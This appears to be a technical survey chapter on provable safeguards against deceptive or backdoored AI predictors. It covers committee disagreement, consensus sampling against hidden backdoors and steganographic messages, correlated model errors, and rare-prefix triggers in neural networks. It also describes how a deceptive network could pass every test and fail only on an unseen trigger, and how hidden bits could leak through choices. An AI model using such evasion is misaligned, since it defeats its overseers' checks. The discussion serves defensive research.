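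In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) proved a general theorem for a committee of two. For each input in a random stream, the learner draws two hypotheses from the posterior and queries the input's label only if they disagree on it. After a long enough run of agreements, it stops querying and predicts with random draws from the posterior.

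Agreement between two draws tells us about the truth because the theorem assumes that the truth was drawn from the prior. Given the data, the truth then has the same distribution as a committee member, so the chance that a member is wrong equals the chance that two members disagree. A long run of agreements is therefore good evidence that the error is small.

The number of queries is small because $m$ random examples carry only about $d \log m$ bits in total, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. If every query is expected to yield at least $g$ bits, the gaps between queries have to keep growing. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of queries stays below

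$$\frac{10(d+1)}{g}\,\ln\frac{4m}{\delta}$$

where $m$ is now the theorem's limit on the number of inputs examined. For one family of geometric problems, Freund and colleagues prove that $g$ is at least 0.672 bits. With that value, $d = 10$ and $\delta = 5\%$, about 3,700 queries are enough for an error below 1%, and about 4,500 for an error below 0.01%.

Like a PAC guarantee, this theorem does little against deception, because it limits only the average error on random inputs. It also assumes noiseless labels, exact draws from the posterior, and a prior that gives each hypothesis's probability of being true. Under that last assumption, a deceptive hypothesis with a thousand times the prior weight of an honest one is a thousand times more likely to be true.

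Without that last assumption, the committee may have to be very large. On the night of the first shipment in the warehouse, the deceptive hypothesis $D$ had 4/9 of the weight. Two independent draws had a 20% chance of both being $D$, and ten draws had only a 0.03% chance of all being $D$. But if $D$ had a thousand times the weight of the truth $T$, ten draws would have a 99% chance of all being $D$, and the committee would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of including $T$. The required committee size grows in proportion to the ratio of $D$'s weight to $T$'s, as the number of queries did under Kosoy's margin rule.

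### Ensembles in imitation learning

Nobody can sample exactly from the posterior over large neural networks, so the usual substitute is an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately for the same task. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) adds an ensemble to DAgger, a method in which an expert corrects a learner in the situations the learner reaches. It trains ten small networks on the expert's actions. The learner may act only if the variance of the networks' proposed actions, called doubt, is low and the average proposal is close to the expert's action. Otherwise the expert acts.

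They tested the two conditions separately on a simulated pendulum, letting the learner act in equally large regions under each. The doubt condition let it act mainly near situations it had seen in training, while the other condition also let it act where it agreed with the expert by chance. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still used the method as a baseline.

Menda and colleagues support the rule with assumptions rather than a theorem. They assume that experts avoid danger, which makes unfamiliar situations more likely to be dangerous, and that disagreement among the networks shows which situations are unfamiliar. The second assumption fails when the networks share a fault. If all ten have learned to open the gate for a valuable shipment, there is no disagreement among them that night.

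*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds on both regret and queries, but its learner uses the whole class of functions instead of a sample. The learner queries the expert when its prediction differs too much from that of some function that still fits the expert's earlier answers well enough. The number of queries depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how long new situations can keep revealing disagreements that earlier ones did not. For a finite class of $N$ functions, the eluder dimension can be as high as $N-1$, which is also the worst case for the unanimity rule.

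### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

Unanimity works for short answers, but two models will almost never write the same long program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore compares the probabilities that models give to an output. It addresses dangers that inspection can't reveal, such as a well-hidden backdoor in a program or a secret message encoded in an image. If one model planted a backdoor, the others would probably have given that exact program a very low probability.

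Their algorithm takes $k$ models, a number $s$ of models that the owner assumes to be safe, and a limit of $R$ rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and let it write a candidate output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to this candidate.
3. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all $k$.

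If no candidate is accepted in $R$ rounds, the algorithm abstains.

Suppose three models can write the control program for the warehouse gate, and the third usually plants a backdoor. With $s = 2$:

| Candidate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.225 | 64% |
| Program B | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0.050 | 0.2245 | 64% |
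| Program with backdoor | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

Consensus sampling produces the backdoor at most 0.22% of the time, however many rounds it runs, whereas a model picked at random would produce it 30% of the time.

### Why the risk is bounded

To prove the bound, let $p_{(1)}(y) \le p_{(2)}(y) \le \dots$ be the probabilities that the models give to an output $y$, in increasing order. In each round, the probability that $y$ is the candidate is the average of these values over all $k$ models. The acceptance rule divides by this average, so it cancels, and the round outputs $y$ with probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest values. Over $R$ rounds, the probability of outputting $y$ is at most $R$ times that average.

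Now let $U$ be any set of unsafe outputs and $S$ the $s$ models least likely to produce one. For each output, the $s$ smallest probabilities can't add up to more than the probabilities under the models in $S$. So the algorithm's risk $q(U)$ satisfies

$$q(U) \le R \sum_{y \in U} \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in S} p_i(U)$$

The risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models. The owner doesn't need to know which models these are or which outputs are unsafe.

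Let $Z$ be the sum over all outputs of the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. This is the chance that a round produces an output, so the algorithm abstains with probability

$$(1-Z)^R$$

With $R = 10$, $Z = 0.5$ and an average risk of $10^{-6}$, the theorem limits the risk to $10^{-5}$, and the algorithm abstains once in 1,024 tries. Because the algorithm usually stops early, the exact factor multiplying the average risk is $(1-(1-Z)^R)/Z$, which here is just under 2 instead of 10.

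For $s = 1$ and $R = 1$, consensus sampling uses the minimum rule of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, with trained models in place of the top set and abstention in place of a query. But their imitator learns from each answer, so its queries become rare. Consensus sampling by itself learns nothing when it abstains, so it is just as likely to abstain if the same question comes up again.

Kalai and colleagues also show that an adversary who controls the other models can do little more than if the safe models wrote $R$ drafts and the adversary could only choose one of them or force an abstention. With $R = 10$, the adversary has 11 options, so its choice can convey about 3.5 bits of information. This adds up over many answers, and 20 answers could in the worst case carry a 67-bit secret.

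### How many safe models to assume

With $s = 1$, one safe model is enough to keep the risk low, but a single bad model can force the algorithm to abstain by giving a probability near zero to everything the others write. A higher $s$ makes this harder but requires more safe models. If two of three models always write the same backdoored program and the third never does, then with $s = 2$ each round outputs that program with probability one half.

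When a majority of the models are safe, Kalai and colleagues can also bound how often the algorithm abstains. The bound depends on the safe models' overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives to that output. With three models, $s = 2$ and an overlap of at least 0.2 between the safe ones, the algorithm abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$ after $R$ rounds, which falls below 1% at 44 rounds. They also prove that any method that abstains less often must have a higher worst-case ratio between its risk and that of the $s$ models it is compared with.

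### Two tests

The first experiment used random 64-bit strings instead of a language model. One safe source was uniform, and the other slightly favoured 1s over 0s. An unsafe source hid a message of up to 16 bits. As the theory predicts, the algorithm suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones, because the safe sources were less likely to produce a long message by chance.

The second experiment used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B and 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in images that looked normal. Picking a source at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time. With $s = 2$, consensus sampling never produced such an image in this run. Its abstention rate was 37% with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and zero with four.

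These rates are close to what the formula predicts. The ordinary sources had identical distributions, and the third source gave their images zero probability, so $Z$ was about 1/2 and the predicted rates are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because real safe models are never identical.

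### When safe models overlap too little

Safe models may agree about everything important and still word it differently. Suppose two models write a text with 500 independent choices between two wordings. At each choice, one model picks the first wording 60% of the time and the other picks it 40%. Their overlap over the whole text is at most about one in 27,000. With these two models and $s = 1$, consensus sampling would almost always abstain after ten rounds.

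More rounds don't solve this safely. The values in the table use the exact factor from above and an assumed average risk of $10^{-6}$ for the safest $s$ models.

| $Z$ | Rounds | Chance of abstaining | Risk at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 90% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 500 | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 10 | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 5 million | 0.7% | 99% |

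The share of unsafe answers among those the algorithm gives can be as high as the average risk divided by $Z$, regardless of the number of rounds. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the models' overlap is much larger than their average risk.

*Defense via Consensus* (2026) ran into this problem when it applied the method to four language models with $s = 1$ and up to 20 rounds. The algorithm accepted only one or two medical answers, too few to estimate how often accepted answers were harmful.

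Kalai and colleagues see low overlap as the next problem to work on. They note that a good model tends to continue a text in the style it began in, which should raise overlap somewhat. Overlap is also higher for short or tightly specified answers, and for a yes-or-no decision it is the same as agreement. For longer outputs, they suggest having a small trusted model write the text while large models give brief hints and check the result. This gives the large models few opportunities to hide anything, but it limits the quality of the text to what the small model can achieve with their help.

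*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) instead proposes reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. After $R$ rejections, it takes the candidates that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the highest total probability under the $k-s$ models that favour it most. If $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ the risk in this last step, the total risk is at most

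$$R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

The second term is small only when $R$ is many times larger than $1/Z$, although the paper calls it negligible because it shrinks exponentially as $R$ grows. With $R = 10$, $Z = 0.5$ and an average risk of $10^{-6}$, the first term is $10^{-5}$ and the second can be nearly $10^{-3}$, so never abstaining could make the bound about a hundred times larger. With the same $R$ and $Z = 0.01$, the second term can reach 90%.

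In the paper's experiments, which simulated unsafe models by perturbing the probabilities of safe ones, the share of requests answered by a safe model rose from 12.6% with the original method to 77.4% with the new one. This measure counts an abstention as a failure. The original method abstained on 75.8% of requests, and an unsafe model answered the remaining 11.7%. With the new method, an unsafe model answered 22.6% of requests. The new method therefore took a larger proportion of its answers from safe models, but it also gave an unsafe model's answer about twice as often. The original method is better for an owner who can ask the guard when the algorithm abstains.

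### When the models share a fault

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different random starting points and checking how well they agree. Evan Hubinger doubted that such a population would resemble the top hypotheses of a posterior. He argued that networks from the same training process are likely to be highly correlated, because large networks vary little between runs, and probably vary less as they grow. Ten networks trained this way might therefore all fail at the same time.

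A developer could instead use models from different companies, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

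*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates. For $N$ estimates with correlation $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent estimates is

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Thirty estimates are then worth only 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise this above 1.7. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in groups of people. By the same formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

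A committee that requires unanimity fails only when every member is wrong in the same way, and average correlations can still understate this risk. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more often than their pairwise correlations would suggest. If each model were independently wrong 20% of the time, all 15 would be wrong on about one question in 30 billion.

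*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested unanimity with four models from different families. Their unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on a set of mathematics problems, but only 77% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and 70% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Mistakes in the answer keys may account for some of these failures. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a panel of models answered medical exam questions, and its level of agreement was barely better than chance at separating right conclusions from wrong ones. The record of how the panel reached agreement was more informative.

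Requiring unanimity still protects better than a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a rule that answered only when all 15 agreed would have been wrong on at most 1.6%. That rule would also have abstained whenever a single weak model disagreed.

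Choosing the models carefully can reduce the correlation between their errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how differently 38 models generate text by compressing their outputs together, since shared patterns make the combined file smaller. The pairs that differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. How much the texts differed in meaning had almost no bearing on this agreement. For software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The correlation may be highest on unusual inputs, because *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written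 by different models were most likely to fail together on edge cases.

None of these studies measured deception. Models may make the same honest mistakes because they learned from the same misleading texts, but this doesn't show that their hidden goals would coincide. Two deceptive models with different goals might plant different backdoors, and each would give the other's backdoor a low probability. But they could also recognize the same opportunity, such as the first valuable shipment, and if both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, they necessarily give the same answer.

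For $s = 1$, the owner's total risk is at most the chance that the committee has no safe member, plus $R$ times the risk of a safe one. If each of five models had an independent 1% chance of being deceptive, all five would be deceptive in one case out of ten billion. But if a flaw in their shared training method made all five deceptive in 0.5% of cases, training more models the same way would not reduce the chance of having no safe member below 0.5%. The theorem holds however correlated the models are, because it guarantees only that the committee is nearly as safe as its safest members. Comparing models cannot add a safe one to a committee that has none, whereas more data can raise the weight of a true hypothesis in a mixture.

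## Neural networks as approximate Bayesian mixtures

A single network can act as a mixture, without a committee to compare several networks. If a developer trains it to predict sequences from many sources, the lowest possible average log loss is that of the Bayesian mixture over those sources. Real networks only come close to this optimum. Li and Teng proved in 2026 that a network can match the mixture almost perfectly on average and still make about a million errors in a rare environment where the exact mixture would make at most 30.

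### Why training on many tasks leads to a mixture

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) starts from a training procedure that picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it, adjusts the network to lower its log loss on that sequence, and repeats with a new task. The network is not told which task produced the sequence.

Suppose the tasks are the three guards from the first warehouse example. A quarter of the training logs come from the guard who always locks the gate, a quarter from the one who leaves it open for shipments, and half from the one who tosses a coin. Of the logs that begin with three locked nights and then a first shipment, half continue with a locked gate. To minimize log loss, the network must therefore give "locks" a probability of 1/2, the same probability the mixture gave. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because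 the frequencies in the training data already follow it.

In general, let $\rho$ be the network's predictions and $\xi$ the mixture in which each task's prior weight is its share of the training data. The network's average log loss on a whole sequence is

$$H(\xi) + \mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

where $H(\xi)$ is the average loss of the mixture itself. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if $\rho$ equals $\xi$, so the mixture is the only optimum. Its prior weights no longer depend on program length, and a developer can change them by changing the data.

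The network's parameters stay fixed after training, but its predictions still adapt to the context, meaning the part of the sequence that has already arrived. Once the log contains an entry for a locked gate on the night of the shipment, the ideal network rules out the second guard, just as the mixture does.

If the training tasks are varied enough, the network's target becomes Solomonoff's mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated training data by running random programs for up to 1,000 steps each. They proved that, under mild conditions, sampling programs from any computable distribution that gives every program some probability still produces a universal mixture. The distribution they used yielded interesting programs 137 times as often as uniform sampling. A network converges to the universal mixture only if it can represent the mixture and training finds the right parameters, and Grau-Moya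 and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

When the exact mixture is computable, trained networks can come very close to it. In one experiment on binary sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, the largest Transformer predicted new sequences of 256 symbols as well as the exact Bayesian method did. It failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, although the exact method works at any length. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for coins whose bias changes at unknown times, the total losses of the networks and the exact method differed by about 0.01 nats over 256 symbols.

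Nobody can compute the exact mixture for a large language model, but researchers can test indirectly whether the model approximates it. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian forecaster can't expect its own forecast to rise or fall. Genewein and colleagues cite Falck and others, who found systematic violations of this rule in leading models. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gap between network and mixture to limited capacity, limited data and imperfect optimization, and they describe finding practical bounds on it as an open problem.

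### How a small gap grows

Li and Teng ask how much such a gap can matter. They suppose that $\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$ is at most $\eta$ bits, which means that the network's average log loss on a whole sequence is within $\eta$ bits of the optimum. Now let the owner use the network in an environment $T$ with prior weight $w$. The exact mixture's expected total squared error there is at most $\ln(1/w)$. For the network's error $S(T,\rho)$, they prove that

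$$S(T,\rho) \le 1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

with the constant rounded up. The second term contains $1/w$ instead of its logarithm, as the bound for MAP prediction did. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $w = 2^{-30}$, the first term contributes about 33 and the second about 1.2 million.

The factor $1/w$ comes from dominance, which only guarantees that a string has at least $w$ times the probability $T$ gives it. So a history that is certain to occur in the owner's environment may make up only a fraction $w$ of the training data, and mistakes on it would then add very little to the average loss.

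### An error behind a rare prefix

To show that no better bound is possible in general, Li and Teng construct a predictor with a hidden fault:

1. Take an environment that always produces the same sequence. Choose a prefix, meaning an opening stretch of that sequence, and let $q$ be the probability that the mixture gives it.
2. Copy the mixture's predictions everywhere except at the next $N$ steps of the sequence after the prefix. At those steps, give both symbols a probability of 1/2.
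3. Add up the cost. Under the mixture, each changed step comes up with probability at most $q$, and replacing a prediction with even odds costs at most one bit. The KL divergence is therefore at most $qN$.
4. Set $N$ to $\eta/q$, rounded down, so that the divergence stays within $\eta$.

The prefix is certain to occur in the environment itself. The predictor then assigns probability 1/2 to a symbol that is certain to come, $N$ times in a row, and adds 1/2 to its squared error each time.

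For example, suppose the training logs come from $2^{30}$ warehouses in equal shares, and each log starts with its warehouse's 30-bit serial number. At the owner's warehouse, the guard always locks the gate. The mixture gives this warehouse's serial number a probability of $2^{-30}$, so with $\eta = 0.001$ the network can give "locks" a probability of 1/2 on each of the next 1,073,741 nights, or almost 3,000 years. Its total squared error over those nights is about 537,000. The exact mixture's total squared error would be 15, all from predicting the serial number. The network could also give "locks" a probability slightly below 1/2, with a loss of little more than one bit a night, and it would then predict the wrong action about a million times.

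For Solomonoff's mixture and every $\eta > 0$, infinitely many computable environments allow an error on the order of $\eta/w$. The proof uses sequences that begin with a long random-looking string, because the mixture gives such a string about as little probability as it gives the whole environment.

Feedback doesn't correct the network's fault. In a mixture, each wrong prediction lowers the weight of the hypotheses that made it. The network's context contains the same evidence, up to a million locked gates in a row, but its parameters are fixed and nothing in training forced it to respond correctly after this prefix.

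In practice, training might never include the prefix. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 64 million sequences, and a prefix with probability $2^{-30}$ would have a 94% chance of appearing in none of them. Their networks' close match to exact methods doesn't rule out such faults either. For the changing coins, the difference was 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits. A network could differ by that little on average and still give even odds on all 256 symbols in an environment that supplies one training sequence in 18,000.

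### Averages and shifts

Such a fault barely affects average performance. If the test tasks have the same weights as the training tasks, Li and Teng prove that the network's average squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most $\eta \ln 2$, or about 0.0007 in the example. The error of 537,000 at one warehouse fits within this limit because it has a weight of only $2^{-30}$ and so adds about 0.0005 to the average. A network with such a fault can therefore score nearly perfectly on a benchmark that averages over many tasks.

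Another theorem covers the cases in between. Suppose the test tasks have new weights, none of them more than $C$ times the training weight. The average squared error then exceeds that of a mixture with the new weights by at most

$$\ln 2\,\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2$$

The table shows this limit for $\eta = 0.001$.

| What the network faces | $C$ | Excess squared error, at most |
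|---|---|---|
| The same mix of tasks as in training | 1 | 0.0007 |
| Only tasks from a family that made up 1% of training | 100 | 5.8 |
| Only tasks from a family that made up $2^{-20}$ of training | about a million | 940 |
| One environment with weight $2^{-30}$ | about a billion | 750,000 |

Developers can use this theorem to protect important but rare tasks. Raising a family's share of the training data from $2^{-20}$ to 1% lowers the limit from 940 to 5.8, if $\eta$ stays the same. But developers have to know which tasks matter and be able to generate them.

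Li and Teng also consider training on a power of each sequence's log loss, which penalizes large losses more heavily. Squaring the losses replaces the term $\eta/w$ with its square root, so a value of a million becomes about a thousand. However, $\eta$ then measures the excess of a different quantity and may be harder to keep small. Raising the losses to a power doesn't help with a prefix that is missing from the data, because that prefix adds nothing to the loss at any power.

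They prove that the average error from having finitely many training sequences shrinks exponentially as the number of sequences grows. But the rate in the proof depends on the square of the rarest sequence's probability. If every binary sequence of 256 symbols can occur, the proven decline starts only after more than $10^{150}$ training sequences.

### The prefix as a trigger

Li and Teng don't discuss deception, but the rare prefix can be interpreted as a trigger for it, with the first valuable shipment or a certain date taking the place of the serial number. In both cases, the fault barely changes the loss and does its damage exactly where the owner uses the network.

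But the construction gives the network no goal. The theorem shows only that a network with such a fault can have nearly optimal loss, not that training would find this network instead of one with harmless errors. The argument for Scientist AI that dangerous networks are rare at every level of loss is meant to fill this gap.

Even if a network matched the Bayesian mixture exactly, deception could remain, because the mixture itself may contain deceptive hypotheses. The classical bounds limit the damage from those hypotheses, but they don't limit the damage from errors in the network's approximation.

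### Does gradient descent choose like a Bayesian?

So far the hypotheses have been tasks, and a single network has averaged over them. But training also selects one network out of many, so each network can also be treated as a hypothesis. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger and Kosoy debated whether this selection resembles Bayesian inference.

Hubinger compared gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower its loss, to MAP prediction with some kind of simplicity prior. Gradient descent ends with a single network, whereas Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator needs all the leading hypotheses. Hubinger accepted that gradient descent must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but thought most of the danger came from the ways it departs from Bayesian inference.

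Kosoy saw no sharp divide between neural networks and Bayesian mixtures. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it learns from a reasonable amount of data relative to some rich prior. She proposed using a population of networks because, if gradient descent finds the MAP hypothesis, repeated runs might find several of the leading hypotheses. Hubinger doubted this would work because such networks are so highly correlated.

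She also suggested training a second network to make the opposite prediction and comparing how easily the two train. In the warehouse example, the second network would have to fit the whole log but predict an open gate on the night of the shipment. If it trained about as easily as the first, the log would not be enough to tell which prediction was right, and the learner should ask the guard.

Experiments suggest that training by gradient descent may resemble drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior, rather than MAP prediction or a mixture. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) compared how often training arrives at a given function with that function's Bayesian posterior probability, for a range of networks and datasets. The posterior probability was the main factor, and the training settings had smaller effects. If so, a deceptive hypothesis with 4/9 of the posterior weight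 would be learned in about four of every nine training runs.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reaches a less favourable conclusion. In an exactly solvable case, gradient descent ends up on a one-dimensional set of parameters, while the Bayesian posterior covers the whole space, so the KL divergence between them is infinite in both directions. Both results could be right, because Mingard compared functions, and many parameter settings compute the same function. Even so, a good match for common outcomes is little evidence about whether one run in a million produces a deceptive network.

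### Triggers that no test contains

Kosoy also proposed training a single network to recognize when it should ask. It would learn only from synthetic environments, drawn from a simplicity prior with limited computing time, where mistakes do no harm. A query scores zero, an exactly right prediction receives a small reward, and a prediction that gives some outcome far too much probability receives a large penalty. With one choice of her formula's parameters, an exact prediction scores 0.1, while giving a 60% probability to an open gate when the true probability is 1% scores −48. She said the formula was probably not quite right. The developer could compare the network's score with the theoretical optimum, and testing it in $n$ environments would reduce the probability of failure to the order of $1/n$.

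Hubinger agreed that this might work against failures that occur at random. But a deceptive network could fail only when it sees something that no test contains. His example was RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number whose prime factors nobody had found. A network could behave well until it sees those factors, and testers can't show them to it because they don't know them. He added that any text from the internet would help a network work out the year and whether it was still in training.

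Kosoy replied that if the real environment is another draw from the prior used in training, no signal distinguishes testing from use, so her network would have nothing to wait for. She said this is what realizability means in a Bayesian setting, since the bounds scale with the prior weight of the true environment and one can therefore proceed as if the prior had generated it. Hubinger accepted that by this definition realizability is "where the difficulty is", but he seriously doubted that the assumption would hold in practice. He expected later training on real data to swamp whatever the network had learned from synthetic environments.

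The theorems of Li and Teng, published five years later, help to locate this disagreement. If the real world is a random draw from the training prior, the average-case theorem applies and a gap of 0.001 bits is harmless. But the owner has only one world. If its weight is $2^{-30}$, the error can be on the order of a million, and a million tests drawn from the prior have only about a 0.1% chance of including the prefix that exposes the error. An approximate mixture needs the truth's weight to be large compared with $\eta$, whereas any positive weight is enough for an exact mixture.

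They also disagreed about what training would find. Kosoy argued that a deceptive network must represent that its prediction is false, so a search powerful enough to find that network should also be able to find one that uses that information to abstain. Hubinger imagined two planners that differ only in their goals. He argued that the deceptive planner can have almost any simple goal, because it behaves well in training in order to deceive, while an honest planner needs the full intended goal, which may take many more bits to specify. Kosoy answered that the goal she had in mind was simple, and that a planner that can't tell training from use has no reason to behave differently in training. Her answer therefore also depends on realizability.

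### The cost of running many hypotheses

Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, so he thought Kosoy's margin rule could require far more computation. He estimated that a gap of 10 bits between the deceptive hypotheses and the truth would make every prediction take about a thousand times as much computation.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* makes a similar estimate for networks trained repeatedly. If one run in ten produces a safe network, about ten runs should give a high chance of including one, and if one in 10,000 does, about 10,000 runs are needed. But ten independent runs would give only a 65% chance in the first case, and reaching 95% would take 29 runs. According to the essay, the runs would probably be almost entirely correlated, so many more would be needed.

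A network trained on many tasks avoids much of this computation because a single pass approximates the average over all of them. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that doing this naively would require a very wide network that runs many programs in parallel, though sharing computations between programs can reduce its size.

The drawback is that the network outputs only the average of the hypotheses' predictions. On the night of the shipment, the mixture gave "locks" a probability of 1/2 because two confident hypotheses disagreed. It would have given the same probability for a guard known to toss a coin. Asking the guard settles the matter in the first case but teaches the learner nothing in the second. A cautious learner needs to tell these cases apart, but can't do so from the network's output.

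Kosoy thought that efficient algorithms could probably consider several plausible hypotheses at once. She pointed out that a deceptive hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm, and that it represents at least two hypotheses, itself and the truth.

### What a practical guarantee would need

A guarantee for a real network would need a limit on its error in the environment where the owner uses it. A low average loss implies such a limit only if that environment, or a family it closely resembles, makes up a substantial share of the training data. Otherwise, the guarantee has to come from an argument about which networks gradient descent finds. Cohen pointed out that neural networks lack error bounds like those for Bayesian mixtures, and suggested that algorithms with proven bounds, such as gated linear networks, might be safer building blocks.

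Feedback would also have to continue, and it would have to update the parameters as well as enter the context. If the owner keeps training the network at the warehouse, each wrong prediction there counts in full instead of being diluted by a factor of $2^{30}$. This can correct a fault only after it has appeared, so it doesn't prevent a first catastrophe. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* warns that the learner may need human answers at any point in the future, because no computable limit on training time guarantees that the hypotheses have stopped disagreeing. Deceptive hypotheses also influence when the learner asks, and could cause it to ask when the human is likely to answer badly.

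Finally, the learner would need a measure of disagreement that is feasible to compute and works in unfamiliar situations. Candidates include repeated training runs, a network trained to predict the opposite, and a reward for abstaining, but each relies on networks that are themselves approximations. A network trained to abstain when it is unsure could fail to abstain after one rare prefix and still earn almost the same average reward.

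## Online guarantees in alignment research plans since 2015

In 2015 Paul Christiano proposed that safety researchers assume a future predictor would come with an online guarantee, and work out what they could build with it. Ten years later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute planned to rely on such a guarantee only where a small number of errors could not do serious harm. The guarantee limits total error, which offers little protection against one badly timed error, and nobody has proved such a limit for neural networks.

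### A definition of "predicts well"

Christiano wanted to know whether someone with a good predictor could use it to build a safe AI system, and he wanted an answer before any such predictor existed. He therefore needed to define "good". Many definitions assume that the questions come from a particular distribution. Christiano found such assumptions hard to work with and thought they could change the outcome of arguments about safety. An online guarantee avoids them because it limits the predictor's regret on every sequence.

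He conceded that this description is crude, even for algorithms designed to have such a guarantee, but it was precise enough to test plans on paper. A predictor can satisfy the guarantee while gaining trust through accurate answers to trivial questions and then giving wrong answers to important ones. Any plan that such a predictor could defeat therefore needs a stronger assumption.

### Zero significant mistakes

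The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set a more demanding goal. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) wanted guarantees that after some period a system "makes zero significant mistakes".

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" lists eight research topics. The first is inductive ambiguity identification, which means noticing when the training data don't settle the answer. The paper uses an old parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Every Soviet tank was photographed on a sunny day and every American tank on a cloudy one, so the network learned only to measure brightness. A better learner would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank under clouds and ask about the first one it saw, but it should ask only when necessary.

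KWIK learning, in which the learner answers only when all plausible hypotheses agree, came closest to this goal. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), based on a talk by Jessica Taylor, discusses it under the only problem the talk covers in technical detail. But Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple classes, such as small finite sets, and the guarantees required realizability. One variant tolerated some failures of realizability, but the number of labels it needed could grow exponentially with dimension, even for linear hypotheses.

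They also considered conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, but found this insufficient because a single error could be unacceptable. Another suggestion was to use one joint distribution over the answers to all questions, which might need only a "grain of truth", meaning a good distribution somewhere in the mixture. The bounds for Bayesian mixtures assume the same condition.

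### Repairing the prior

Taylor also examined whether better priors could keep deceptive hypotheses from gaining so much weight. Taylor's essay *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, written by mid-2017, imagines people who want to know what someone sealed in a room will say after thinking for a year. They feed sensor data to a predictor and act on its forecast. Each repair to the predictor creates an opening for a different attack:

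1. Agents inside a hypothesis can take into account that someone is feeding these data to a predictor with a particular prior. Solomonoff's mixture can't do this by itself, which gives them an advantage. A new kind of predictor might remove the advantage by asking where in the universe predictors receive such data.
2. Aliens could then guess the data and build many predictors that receive them, followed by a manipulative message. Most predictors with these data would belong to the aliens, so the humans' predictor would forecast the message.
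3. Ruling out simulations wouldn't be enough, because the aliens could build physical copies of Earth and influence what the person in the room says.
4. Giving more weight to predictors whose forecasts affect more of the universe would favour the original Earth. But the aliens could exploit any mistake about which parts of the universe matter, and people would have to get this right before they had a predictor to help them.
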